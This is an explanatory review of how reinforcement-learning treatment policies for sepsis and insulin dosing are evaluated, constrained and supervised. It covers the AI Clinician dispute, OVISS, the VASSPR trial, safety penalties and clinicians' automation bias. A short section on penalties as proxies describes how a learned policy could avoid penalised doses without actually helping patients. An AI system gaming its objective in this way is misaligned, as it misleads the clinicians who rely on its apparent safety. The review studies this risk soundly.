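Fitted Q evaluation uses every patient's record, including those whose doctors disagreed with the policy. It resembles the calculation that produces a learned policy, but assumes that later choices follow the policy under test instead of being the best available:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × average of Q(s′, π(s′))

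Here π(s′) is the dose that the policy recommends in the next state. Researchers start with a guess for every value and use it to calculate the right-hand side for each recorded step. They then fit a statistical model that predicts these results from the state and the dose, and repeat both steps with the model's predictions as the new values until the values settle. The policy's score is the average value of its recommended doses in patients' first states.

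This method is weak when doctors never gave the recommended dose to similar patients. The right-hand side still requires a value for that dose, so the model has to extrapolate, and any error carries over into its value estimates for earlier decisions.

Doubly robust methods combine a model with weights. For a single decision, the formula is:

V = average of [q(s, π(s)) + w × (R − q(s, a))]

Here q is the model's prediction and a is the treatment the patient received. Suppose the model predicts that 90% of a group of similar patients would survive on the recommended dose, but only 80% of those who received it survived. The second term averages −10 percentage points, which corrects the estimate to 80%. The estimate is right on average if either the model or the weights are right, but both can be wrong if they leave out the same confounder.

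The choice of evaluation method can change the conclusion. Gottesman and colleagues' learned policy seemed to outperform doctors under a weighted doubly robust method, but the advantage disappeared when the same policy was evaluated on the same records using weighted importance sampling without a model. *Position* (2024), a critique of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, lists the lack of standard evaluation measures as a major problem.

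Even a single decision can be hard to evaluate. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a doubly robust method to study which drug, if any, doctors should add to norepinephrine in the first three hours of septic shock. Among 2,415 patients at a Boston hospital, adding epinephrine appeared to reduce mortality by 9.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 19.4). In a second database of 568 patients, it appeared to increase mortality by 0.7 points, with an interval from a 26-point decrease to a 28-point increase. The second database was too small to confirm or refute the first result.

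### Why withholding treatment can score well

In Gottesman and colleagues' tests, one version of weighted importance sampling gave the highest score to a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors. This happened because the method gives weight only to patients whose treatment matched the policy, and patients who received neither treatment are mostly the least ill.

Suppose doctors care for 1,000 patients. 700 are mildly ill, receive no drugs and have a 5% death rate. The other 300 are severely ill, all receive drugs, and half of them die. The overall death rate is 18.5%. When researchers evaluate the policy of never treating anyone, they exclude all 300 severely ill patients because those patients received drugs, so the estimated death rate is 5%. The policy appears to prevent almost three-quarters of deaths, although it would deny treatment to everyone who needs it.

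The same gap in the data can mislead the software during training. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the worst organ failure scores. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively, and many die anyway, so the records link aggressive treatment with death. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes the same problem, with common treatments for the sickest patients scoring consistently low while rare ones can score high based on very little data.

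Missing information can also bias a policy towards too much treatment. In *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2021), the learned policy consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Doctors had given these patients vasopressors only about 40% of the time, and less often in the last ten hours. The researchers point out that families and doctors often decide together to stop life support, and that the data did not record those decisions. Software trained on such records may recommend the drug as if stopping it had caused the deaths.

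Patients' prognosis can make a policy look better than it is. People who are less ill at the start tend to do better whatever the treatment, so a reward based on their final condition partly measures their initial condition.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used weighted importance sampling to compare the AI Clinician with doctors, scoring survival as +100 and death as −100. They rebuilt the patient model and learned a new policy 500 times, and the best policy had a much higher estimated value than doctors' treatment. They reported that deaths were least common among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

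Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, had already shown that the second kind of evidence is unreliable. They plotted deaths against the difference between the actual dose and the dose recommended by a learned policy. The curve was U-shaped, with the fewest deaths where the two doses agreed. They got the same shape for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone, so the shape was not evidence that the learned policy was good. The shape arose because sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most recommended doses were so small compared with the largest doses doctors gave that the difference was mostly the actual dose.

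Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, criticised the main result. They noticed that in most of the 500 repetitions, a policy of giving no drugs also scored higher than doctors. They argued that importance sampling gives almost no weight to cases in which the software's recommendation differs from the doctor's treatment. Difficult patients could therefore have almost no effect on a policy's score if it recommended different treatment for them.

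They also built their own version from the records of 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. The best policy had an estimated value of 40, compared with 15 to 20 for doctors, a difference that corresponds roughly to a fall in deaths from 40% to 30%. Yet this policy recommended no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure was below the recommended minimum of 65 mmHg for much of a 15-hour period.

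Jeter and colleagues also objected to the AI Clinician's four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a vasopressor within a single step. The step's summary may then show normal pressure and a dose of vasopressor, from which the software could learn to give the drug to patients with normal pressure.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that the no-drug policy scored well because its estimate included only the healthiest patients. They said the same bias could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because on average it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. If the bias had dominated, the software would have recommended no drugs for most patients. They also rejected the re-creation as a test of their system, because it used a different model and only a small fraction of the patients. They added that one patient's record proved little, especially as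 that patient's doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 mmHg for more than ten hours.

Komorowski and colleagues were right about the re-creation, and their reply explains the no-drug score. The estimate for the AI Clinician remains doubtful, though, because patients whose treatment matches a policy can be unrepresentative in other ways, such as having short stays. Komorowski and colleagues also accepted that little can be inferred where the software and the doctors disagree, whichever is right, and those are the cases in which using the software would change a patient's treatment. They called four-hour steps coarse and described the system as a proof of concept, far from ready for patients.

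*Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) tested the AI Clinician more directly by running its developers' published code on 20,090 intensive care admissions. In 15 of the 750 patient states, doctors had chosen the treatment the policy recommended no more than 1% of the time. One of these states appeared 632 times in the training data, and patients in it had mostly normal measurements. Doctors' most common choice for them was no vasopressor and 30 millilitres of fluid, barely enough to keep a drip open. The policy recommended 848 millilitres and a moderate dose of vasopressor, a combination doctors had given only six times in that state.

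Ji and colleagues then read the medical notes of a patient in that state. She was recovering well from heart surgery, and her doctors were giving her drugs to remove excess fluid. The recommended treatment would probably have increased her risk of fluid in the lungs. The developers had excluded treatments that doctors almost never used, but six examples were evidently enough for this one to be kept.

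The recommendations may also depend on arbitrary choices in the software. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 states and learned a policy, then repeated the process four times from different random starting points. The new policies recommended the same treatment as the first only 26% of the time. With 200 states, agreement with the first policy fell to 14%. The policies' estimated values are too uncertain to show which policy, if any, is best.

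### What OVISS estimated

OVISS has a simpler task than the AI Clinician because it decides only when to start vasopressin. Kalimouttou and colleagues used weighted importance sampling to estimate that the policy would score 31 more reward points per patient than doctors did (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In the smallest test group, 628 patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data, the interval ran from 48 points fewer to 129 more.

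They also used a regression to compare hours when doctors followed the policy with hours when they did not, adjusting for recorded differences between patients. Agreement with the policy was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91) and about half the odds of needing dialysis or similar treatment (odds ratio 0.47). The odds of needing a ventilator were the same.

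Of the 2,362 patients for whom the policy recommended vasopressin and whose doctors gave it, only 14% received it in the recommended hour. The Bottom Line warns that the regression relies heavily on cases where the policy and the doctors agreed, which can make the result unstable. The researchers capped the largest weights to limit this instability, but capping can introduce bias. The training method also did not penalise the policy for choosing actions that doctors had never taken in a given state.

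The E-value measures how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain a result away. The calculation needs a risk ratio. When deaths are common, the square root of the odds ratio is a reasonable approximation, so the risk ratio here is √0.81, or 0.90. A 19% reduction in the odds of death is therefore only about a 10% reduction in the risk. For a ratio below 1, the formula uses its inverse, here 1 ÷ 0.90 = 1.11:

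E = 1.11 + √[1.11 × (1.11 − 1)] = 1.46

This matches the published figure. A factor linked to both following the policy and surviving, with a risk ratio of 1.46 for each, could account for the whole association. The same formula gives about 1.27 for the confidence limit closest to 1, so a weaker confounder could make the result statistically non-significant.

Murray and colleagues consider 1.46 only moderately robust, because the data lacked several things that strongly affect survival in sepsis, including the antibiotics patients received, bacterial culture results, and whether doctors had controlled the source of infection, for example by draining an abscess. An attentive team might give both antibiotics and vasopressin sooner. Its patients' treatment would then match the policy more often, and more of them would survive, even if the timing of vasopressin made no difference. Kalimouttou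 and colleagues suggest closer monitoring as one possible explanation for their result.

They also ran two tests that should have found no association. In one, they checked whether following the policy predicted whether patients died in an odd- or even-numbered hour, which the policy could not plausibly affect. The odds ratio of 1.17 (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.44) was not statistically significant, which is reassuring, but the interval is wide enough to allow a spurious association as large as the effect on deaths.

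Murray and colleagues' other main criticism is of the simple rules that the researchers compared with the policy. These rules started vasopressin when lactate exceeded 4 mmol/L, when the norepinephrine dose exceeded 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute, or when blood pressure was still low 12 hours after shock began. All three did worse than doctors' usual practice. But doctors typically started vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.37 micrograms, so the second rule delayed it well beyond usual practice. Murray and colleagues suggest thresholds of 2 mmol/L, 0.25 micrograms and 6 hours instead. If one of these rules did as well as OVISS, hospitals could use that simple rule instead.

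In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical care physician Natalie Achamallah cautioned that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning decides when to start vasopressin better than clinicians do. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a 2026 review, nevertheless cites the study among reasons to think that doctors could start vasopressin earlier, at lower norepinephrine doses than guidelines recommend.

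### The VASSPR trial

*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of VASSPR, a randomised trial that tested earlier vasopressin in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital switched every month between advising staff to start vasopressin at the lower norepinephrine threshold, 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and at the higher one, 0.4. The strategy each hospital used first was chosen at random. The comparison therefore did not depend on which doctors were more attentive or which patients were sicker. Doctors could still depart from the advice for any patient.

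HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) reports the results for 3,959 patients, published in October. By day 28, 31.8% of patients under the early strategy and 33.0% under the late strategy had died, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The typical patient had the same number of dialysis-free days under both. Lead investigator Peltan told Europa Press (*Administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia*) that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse before starting vasopressin.

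The strategies changed treatment. Among the patients most likely to be affected, 68.0% received vasopressin under the early strategy and 42.7% under the late one. The median dose of other vasopressors before vasopressin started was 0.14 under the early strategy and 0.34 under the late one, fairly close to the 0.20 that OVISS recommended and the 0.37 at which doctors had started it.

The death rates correspond to an odds ratio of about 0.95. Assuming equal groups and ignoring differences between hospitals, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.83 to 1.08. OVISS's estimate of 0.81 lies just outside it. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because many patients in VASSPR would have had the same treatment under either strategy, which dilutes any effect. Even so, given the trial's results, simply starting vasopressin earlier is unlikely to improve survival much.

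The OVISS algorithm, which VASSPR did not test, also uses lactate, organ failure and the time since shock began, so it might still help by identifying which patients need vasopressin early. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to treatment with or without its recommendations. The case for such a trial is weaker now, because part of OVISS's appeal was that earlier vasopressin seemed to save lives in general.

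### Patient simulators

Researchers can also test a policy on simulated patients. This avoids the shortage of matching records, since a simulator can predict the outcome of any dose. The results are only as good as its predictions for doses that real patients seldom received.

The best-established medical simulator is for type 1 diabetes. The universities of Virginia and Padua built it from equations for how the body absorbs food, makes and uses glucose, and responds to insulin. In 2008 the FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal experiments in testing insulin controllers. Developers can test a controller on virtual adults, adolescents and children to find dangerous settings before a first trial in people. It does not replace the human trial, in which patients may misjudge meals, fall ill or have faulty equipment.

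Sepsis has no comparable set of equations, so researchers usually build a simulator from the frequencies in hospital records. The AI Clinician's model reproduced the death rate under ordinary care almost exactly, but optimising a policy in a simulator favours treatments whose benefits the simulator overestimates. If the few patients who received a rare treatment all survived, for example, the simulator may predict that the treatment always works.

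Gottesman and colleagues' results show how large this optimism can be. They scored survival as +100 and death as −100, and discounted by 0.95 per step over an average of 13 steps. With a death rate of m, the value of a policy is then about:

V = 0.95¹³ × [100 × (1 − m) − 100 × m]

Of the patients treated by doctors, 21% died, which gives a value of about 30. If nobody had died, the value would be about 51. The model's own estimates for learned policies reached about 70, which would require every patient to survive and leave intensive care in about half the usual time.

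Ji and colleagues examined such a model's predictions by comparing simulated patients with real ones. For the woman recovering from heart surgery, the model predicted in some runs that she would leave intensive care within four hours of receiving a vasopressor. In practice, staff withdraw the drug and watch patients before discharging them. The simulated doses also hardly changed her blood pressure, although real vasopressors act within half an hour. Another patient, who had severe lung disease, pneumonia and advanced lung cancer, died, but every simulation from the same starting state ended in survival. The model's states included vital signs, blood tests and treatment, none of which would reveal a tumour.

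This kind of inspection needs no new mathematics, and a doctor can do it before anyone considers a trial. It can expose absurd predictions, but a plausible simulated recovery may still be wrong.

Nanayakkara and colleagues tried to make a learned model more realistic by building in equations for the heart and circulation. They also trained several copies of the policy's value model on different samples of patients and measured uncertainty by how much the copies' estimates differed. The estimates differed most when a patient began to deteriorate, which is when a wrong dose would be most dangerous. This happened because such states were rare in the data and could have many causes.

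## Limits built into the system

Tests on past records and simulated patients cannot reveal every dangerous recommendation, so engineers also limit what a system can do. Some limits apply directly to the dose, while others apply during learning or change the objective.

### Limits on the dose

A dose cap is a maximum that the software cannot exceed, whatever it calculates. It limits the harm from a false reading or a bad forecast. But designers have to set the cap high enough for patients who need large doses, so it gives little protection to those who need much less. If a pump can deliver up to 4 units of insulin an hour, a person who needs 0.5 can still receive eight times the right amount.

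A cap on the hourly rate does not limit the total dose, since 4 units of insulin an hour for six hours is 24 units. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) asks manufacturers to explain how a device keeps to the drug's labelling, including the maximum rate and the cumulative amount. It also warns of errors when a pump reaches its physical limit. For example, the integral term in a PID controller can keep growing while the pump is at its maximum, so delivery stays high after glucose has started to fall. Designers usually prevent this by freezing the term until the dose drops below the pump's maximum.

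Some caps cover only part of what a device does. Omnipod users can set a maximum background insulin rate from 0.05 to 30 units an hour. According to an older edition of the Omnipod user guide, this setting has no effect in automatic mode, so a wearer who lowers it for safety may wrongly expect it to limit the software's dosing.

A rate-of-change limit restricts how much each dose can differ from the last, which protects against isolated false readings. Suppose a pump delivers norepinephrine at 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute and can change that rate by at most 0.02 each minute. One false reading can then raise the rate only to 0.12. But if the patient's blood pressure really collapses and the right rate is 0.30, the pump takes ten minutes to reach it. Designers can let insulin doses fall faster than they rise, because lowering the dose is usually safer. With vasopressors such as norepinephrine,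 neither direction is reliably safe, because a sudden stop can make blood pressure collapse.

The Omnipod always stops insulin when the sensor reads below 60 mg/dL, and reduces or stops it earlier if the software predicts that glucose will fall below the target. If glucose is 100 and falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, a pump that waited for 60 would keep delivering insulin for another 20 minutes. Suspension cannot undo an excessive meal dose, and it depends on the sensor being accurate. If the sensor reads 40 mg/dL too high, the reading does not fall to 60 until the true level is 20.

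If the pump has delivered its maximum, or nothing, for too long, it sounds an alarm, restricts automatic delivery and prompts the wearer to check their blood glucose with a meter. A sensor stuck on a high reading could eventually trigger this alarm, but the wearer would already have received the extra insulin.

### When the signal is lost

The FDA guidance defines a fallback mode as the state a closed-loop device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating. Switching everything off is rarely the safest choice, because a person with type 1 diabetes can develop ketoacidosis without insulin, and a patient on a ventilator still needs help breathing. The Omnipod therefore keeps delivering insulin after 20 minutes without sensor readings, but never more than the background rate programmed for manual use. It sounds an alarm after an hour.

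Fallback modes work only for faults the device detects. The faulty FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors sent plausible readings, which gave a pump no obvious sign of a fault. The FDA suggests some devices may need to monitor the sensor for drift and switch to a backup.

Limits set for each treatment separately can also fail to account for interactions between them. The FDA gives the example of a device that controls both blood pressure and depth of anaesthesia. Anaesthetics lower blood pressure, so one controller could deepen anaesthesia while the other raised the vasopressor dose to compensate. Both doses could stay below their caps while the patient received too much of each drug.

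### Staying close to recorded care

A learned policy can recommend a dose that is below every cap and still wrong for the patient. The simplest protection is to allow only treatments that doctors often chose for similar patients. The AI Clinician had such a rule, but it allowed one very unusual recommendation because six examples were enough to satisfy it. A less strict method, conservative Q-learning, lowers the estimated value of doses that are rare in the records, so that a few lucky recoveries do not make a treatment look excellent. Both methods make it harder for software to find a good treatment that doctors have overlooked, and neither corrects a mistake that most doctors share.

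Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, point out another gap. A series of familiar doses can lead to an unfamiliar state. For example, a moderate rate of fluid may be common in any four-hour period, but a patient who receives it for days could retain more fluid than almost anyone in the records. They therefore restrict the states a policy leads to as well as its doses, using constrained optimisation:

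maximise Vᵣ(π), subject to V꜀(π) ≤ c̄ for every safety cost c

Here π is the policy, Vᵣ is its expected total reward, V꜀ is its expected total of one safety cost, and c̄ is the maximum of that cost the designers will accept. The sepsis policy had limits on the time patients spent with oxygen saturation below 92%, the time they spent with urine output below 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour, and the number of unfamiliar combinations of state and dose.

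Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, contrast constraining unsafe time with subtracting a penalty from the reward. Designers who use a penalty must decide how much reward an unsafe event is worth. A constraint lets them state how much unsafe time is acceptable, and the training method adjusts the penalty's weight to meet that limit. But the limit applies to an average over patients, so a limit of one unsafe period per patient would allow 90 patients to have none and ten to have ten each.

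Yan and colleagues tested several methods on records of 18,923 intensive care stays.

| Method | Agreement with doctors | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own treatment | – | 6.3% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 79% | 4.9% |
| Conservative Q-learning with familiarity limit | 91% | 5.5% |
| Oxygen and urine limits only | Almost none | No estimate |
| Oxygen and urine limits with familiarity limit | 55% | 1.4% |

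The fourth method shows why safety constraints are not enough by themselves. In the learned patient model, the policy produced fewer unsafe oxygen and urine readings, but its choices almost never matched doctors' choices, and it changed doses far more abruptly than they did. The model's predictions about the effects of such doses had little basis.

The best policy's 78% reduction in estimated mortality is too large to accept without question. Among the policies in the table, those that departed further from doctors' decisions had lower estimated mortality, and the records contain the least evidence about those departures. The oxygen limit is also subject to the errors of pulse oximeters.

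### Avoiding hopeless states and declining to advise

Software can also learn to avoid treatments that leave little chance of recovery. Designers score death as −1 and every other outcome as 0, without discounting. The value of a treatment is then minus the probability of death, assuming the best care afterwards. A value of −0.95 means that 95% of patients would die even with that care, so the software rules the treatment out if a better one exists. This method doesn't require judging which dose is best, but confounding in hospital records links aggressive treatment with death and can make a useful treatment look hopeless.

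Software can also decline to advise when it is uncertain, for example when several versions of a model disagree by more than a set amount. Nanayakkara and colleagues found the most disagreement when patients began to deteriorate, so such software might stop advising just when doctors wanted help. Declining is still safer than giving a confident wrong answer if a doctor is ready to decide. However, versions trained on the same records can agree on a wrong answer. Yan and colleagues' familiarity limit does not solve this problem at the bedside, because it works only during training and gives no warning when a new patient is unlike those in the records.

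### Penalising dangerous doses

The AI Clinician originally had no rules against obviously dangerous doses, according to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022). Festor, Jia and colleagues set out to add some in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022). Clinicians on the team defined four situations in which a patient would probably receive too much or too little of a treatment, and the researchers looked for these situations at 984,269 decision points in intensive care records. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

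| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Doctors' unsafe decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| B | Mean arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | Vasopressor above 0.65 micrograms per kg per minute | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| C | Mean arterial pressure of 55 mmHg or less, venous pressure of 5 mmHg or less | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
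| D | Mean arterial pressure of 75 mmHg or more, venous pressure of 15 mmHg or more, over 10 litres of fluid retained | More than 240 ml of fluid an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

The original AI Clinician made fewer unsafe recommendations than doctors in scenarios A, B and D. The difference in scenario C could have been due to chance. The statistical test treated every decision as independent, although many came from the same patients, so it probably overstated the certainty of these results.

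The researchers then retrained the system with a 30-point penalty for each unsafe decision, having found by trial and error that this much was needed to change the policy. If survival still counted as +100 and death as −100, as in the original design, each percentage point of survival was worth 2 points. Ignoring discounting, an unsafe dose would need an estimated survival benefit of more than 15 percentage points to outweigh the penalty. Since such a large penalty was needed, the system had probably overestimated the benefit of some unsafe doses.

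| Who chose the treatment | Unsafe decisions | Share of all decision points |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% |

The retrained system made only 12% fewer unsafe decisions than doctors. The penalty discouraged dangerous doses but did not forbid them. A hard rule could have blocked all 18,929, but it would also have blocked some treatments that patients needed. For example, doctors may deliberately raise blood pressure after certain brain haemorrhages.

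Similar reasons may explain some of the doctors' decisions. In scenario A, doctors more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients with low lactate and little organ failure, perhaps because these patients were otherwise fairly well. Some untreated patients were probably near the end of life, although the researchers tried to exclude patients whose treatment doctors were limiting or withdrawing. The researchers did not check whether patients did worse after an "unsafe" decision, so the doctors' total of such decisions is not a count of errors.

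Festor and colleagues argue that the added safety reduced performance only slightly, because the policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, while the doctors' value was about 0. Part of the fall came from the penalties themselves. But a value of 99.5 on a scale from −100 to +100 would mean that almost every patient survived, so these estimates are too high to be a reliable guide to how much the change would harm real patients.

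The choice of scenarios is a more serious limitation. The team measured safety on the training records, using the same four scenarios it had used for the penalties. The results therefore show that the system partly learned the rules, but not that it became safer in other situations. The team lists several hazards it left out, such as giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure. The four scenarios also don't cover the recommendation that Ji and colleagues found for a woman recovering from heart surgery, which was 212 ml of fluid an hour with a moderate dose of vasopressor, so it would have passed.

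### Counting the burden of treatment

A penalty can also represent the burden of treatment. Li, Liu and Kang (2026), in *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, studied patients who took Chinese herbal medicine to keep this inflammatory bowel disease in remission. At each visit, the software chose a reduced, standard or intensified prescription, and its reward was the improvement in remission by the next visit. The researchers used 4,141 intervals between visits to estimate an average reward of 0.864 for always intensifying treatment, compared with 0.063 for doctors' actual choices.

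Always intensifying would give patients with little inflammation extra drugs, costs and safety checks. It may also have scored well because doctors intensified treatment for sicker patients, who had more room to improve. Li and colleagues therefore chose treatments by net benefit:

net benefit = Q(s, a) − κ × b(a) × g(s)

Q is the expected reward, b is the burden of the treatment, and g is larger when the disease is quiet. The coefficient κ sets how much the burden counts. Suppose a patient with quiet disease has an expected reward of 0.5 with intensified treatment and 0.3 with standard treatment. Intensified treatment is better only if its extra burden counts as less than 0.2.

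The resulting policy had an estimated reward of 0.552 before subtracting the burden, which is lower than the reward for always intensifying treatment, as the designers intended. It still intensified treatment at 47% of visits in the lowest third for calprotectin, a marker of bowel inflammation. Whether that is too often depends on κ, which Li and colleagues describe only as tunable. Patients and doctors would need to know its value to judge whether they agree with the trade-off.

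### Safety cases and AMLAS

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe how to build one for software that learns. Their method has six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. If a later stage reveals a problem, engineers return to an earlier one. For scenario D, the reasoning might run as follows:

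1. **Hazard:** too much fluid builds up in the patient and damages organs.
2. **Requirement:** the software must not recommend more than 240 ml an hour to a patient who meets the conditions in scenario D.
3. **Evidence:** engineers count how often the software breaks this requirement on records that it did not learn from.
4. **Argument:** a written explanation connects the result to the claim that the software is safe enough, and states assumptions, such as the accuracy of the venous pressure reading.

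The method makes it easier for an outsider to find a weak step. However, it starts from the safety requirements for the whole system and assumes they are correct. The software can therefore pass every test and still cause harm through a hazard that nobody identified. Festor and colleagues applied the method to the AI Clinician but did not address data management or testing in the field, so their study supplies only part of a safety case.

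Hawkins and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for software that learns from labelled examples, where engineers can mark each answer right or wrong. A treatment policy also needs tests of whole sequences of decisions. For example, a patient given 200 ml an hour receives 10 litres in 50 hours without exceeding scenario D's hourly limit. Imrie and colleagues adapted AMLAS by replacing its fixed datasets with plans for training, internal testing and independent verification. They demonstrated the adapted method on a simulated vehicle, with requirements that covered entire journeys, such as spending no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.

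### Penalties as proxies

One objection to penalties is that they are themselves proxies, and a system can avoid them without helping the patient. In scenario A, any dose of vasopressor takes a recommendation out of the unsafe category, even if blood pressure stays below 55 mmHg. The retrained AI Clinician recommended low doses of vasopressor more often than the original did. Festor and colleagues suggest that it may have been correcting untreated low blood pressure, but a system that had only learned to avoid the penalty could show the same pattern.

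A penalty can work with much less knowledge than a reward needs. A reward for blood pressure has to rank all the possible doses, and a system that pursues it too far can harm the patient. A penalty for a known danger has to be right only about that danger, and the system gains nothing more from it after avoiding the danger. Doctors can often identify such dangers without knowing the best dose. According to the University of York account, they may not know how much fluid a patient with sepsis needs, but they know that more fluid harms someone who already has too much.

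Guarding against every conceivable harm would be impractical. A reader of *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning* made a similar point about stopping optimisation early, noting that a system that had to allow for every possible true goal might stop before it achieved anything useful. Penalising only recognised dangers leaves the system free to treat patients, but does not protect them from dangers nobody has listed.

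## Supervision by clinicians and patients, and monitoring in use

Designers cannot list every danger in advance, so the doctor, nurse or patient who supervises a system has to catch the rest. The supervisor needs to see both the proxy measure and the patient's condition, understand the system's advice, notice when the proxy improves but the patient does not, and act before the patient comes to harm.

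### Time to check a dose

A doctor who reviews one insulin dose a day can read the chart, ask whether the patient is about to miss a meal, and change the dose before anyone gives it. If an insulin pump adjusts the dose every five minutes, spending ten seconds reviewing each change would take the wearer 48 minutes a day and leave them no unbroken sleep. In practice, the wearer watches the glucose trend, the alarms and the settings, and learns of a bad dose only after the pump has delivered it.

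Clinicians and patients may have little time to act after an alarm. If glucose is falling by 1 mg/dL a minute, an alarm at 70 mg/dL leaves 16 minutes before glucose reaches 54 mg/dL, a level at which the brain may start to run short of fuel, and sugar takes about 15 minutes to work. Vasopressors act even faster, so closed-loop systems that give them need a clinician close by.

A system can also give advice too rarely. Some intensive care clinicians who tried the AI Clinician said they would not commit an unstable patient to a risky treatment for a four-hour step, and would want to check the effect of a dose of fluid after an hour or two.

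### Clinicians with the AI Clinician Explorer

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 24 clinicians, most of them senior doctors. The researchers rebuilt the AI Clinician from the records of 18,143 patients with sepsis and added a display, the AI Clinician Explorer. Each clinician thought aloud while deciding whether to increase, reduce or leave unchanged the patient's fluids and vasopressors in four real cases. They had no advice for the first case, a plain recommendation for the second, and a recommendation with some form of explanation for the last two. The researchers picked moments when the software disagreed with doctors' most common choice.

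Clinicians' decisions matched the advice on both treatments about 42% of the time when they saw it and 33% of the time when they did not. Only 24 decisions were made without advice, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Clinicians rated the advice as more useful when it came with an explanation, but they did not follow it more often.

Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout, and two accepted some part of it every time. Three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. The other twelve did what the researchers call negotiating. They might accept the fluids but not the vasopressor, change the dose, or postpone part of the treatment.

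Negotiating is reasonable at the bedside, but estimates of the policy's benefit assume that doctors follow all of it, and nobody has estimated the effect of following half. In the experiment, clinicians departed from the choice that a majority of senior doctors had made without advice in 36 of the 72 decisions with advice, and only six of those 36 fully matched the software. The advice may therefore have led some clinicians to choose a treatment that neither the software nor their colleagues would have chosen.

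### Doctors who received unsafe advice

Sivaraman and colleagues could not say which decisions were right, because nobody knows the best treatment for such patients. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty by writing the advice themselves and making some of it plainly dangerous. One unsafe recommendation was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves and raised blood pressure.

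Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each saw six simulated patients in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. An AI system's dose recommendations were safe for four of the patients and unsafe for two. The doctors first chose their own doses, then saw the AI's recommendation and said whether they would stop a machine from carrying it out.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Including doctors who asked for a senior opinion raises the figure for unsafe recommendations to 92%, which leaves about 6 of the 76 that nobody would have questioned. But doctors had asked for a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, so the software's error did not prompt all of the requests counted in the 92%.

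These rates would create a lot of work if unsafe advice were rare. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 recommendations are unsafe. Doctors who behaved like those in the experiment would stop about 8 of the 10, along with 287 safe ones. They would rarely be right to stop the software, and might gradually give up checking it.

Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors, who looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe but did not look more often at the AI's explanations, the monitor or the chart. They seem to have compared the advice with the view they had already formed of the patient. The nurse, following a script, tried to change each doctor's mind about one unsafe recommendation. Two doctors, both junior, changed their minds and accepted it.

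Supervision is probably worse in practice than in this study, because the doctors had no time pressure and a third of the advice they saw was unsafe. They could also recognise the unsafe advice from the number alone, because the doses were extreme. But before the NICE-SUGAR trial, most intensive care doctors would have thought advice to control glucose tightly was reasonable.

### Automation bias

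Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard evidence against it. The best experiments concern diagnosis, where researchers know the right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The study shows that experts are susceptible, but not how often they would be misled in practice, because the simulated AI was wrong in 12 of 40 test cases, far more often than a real product would be.

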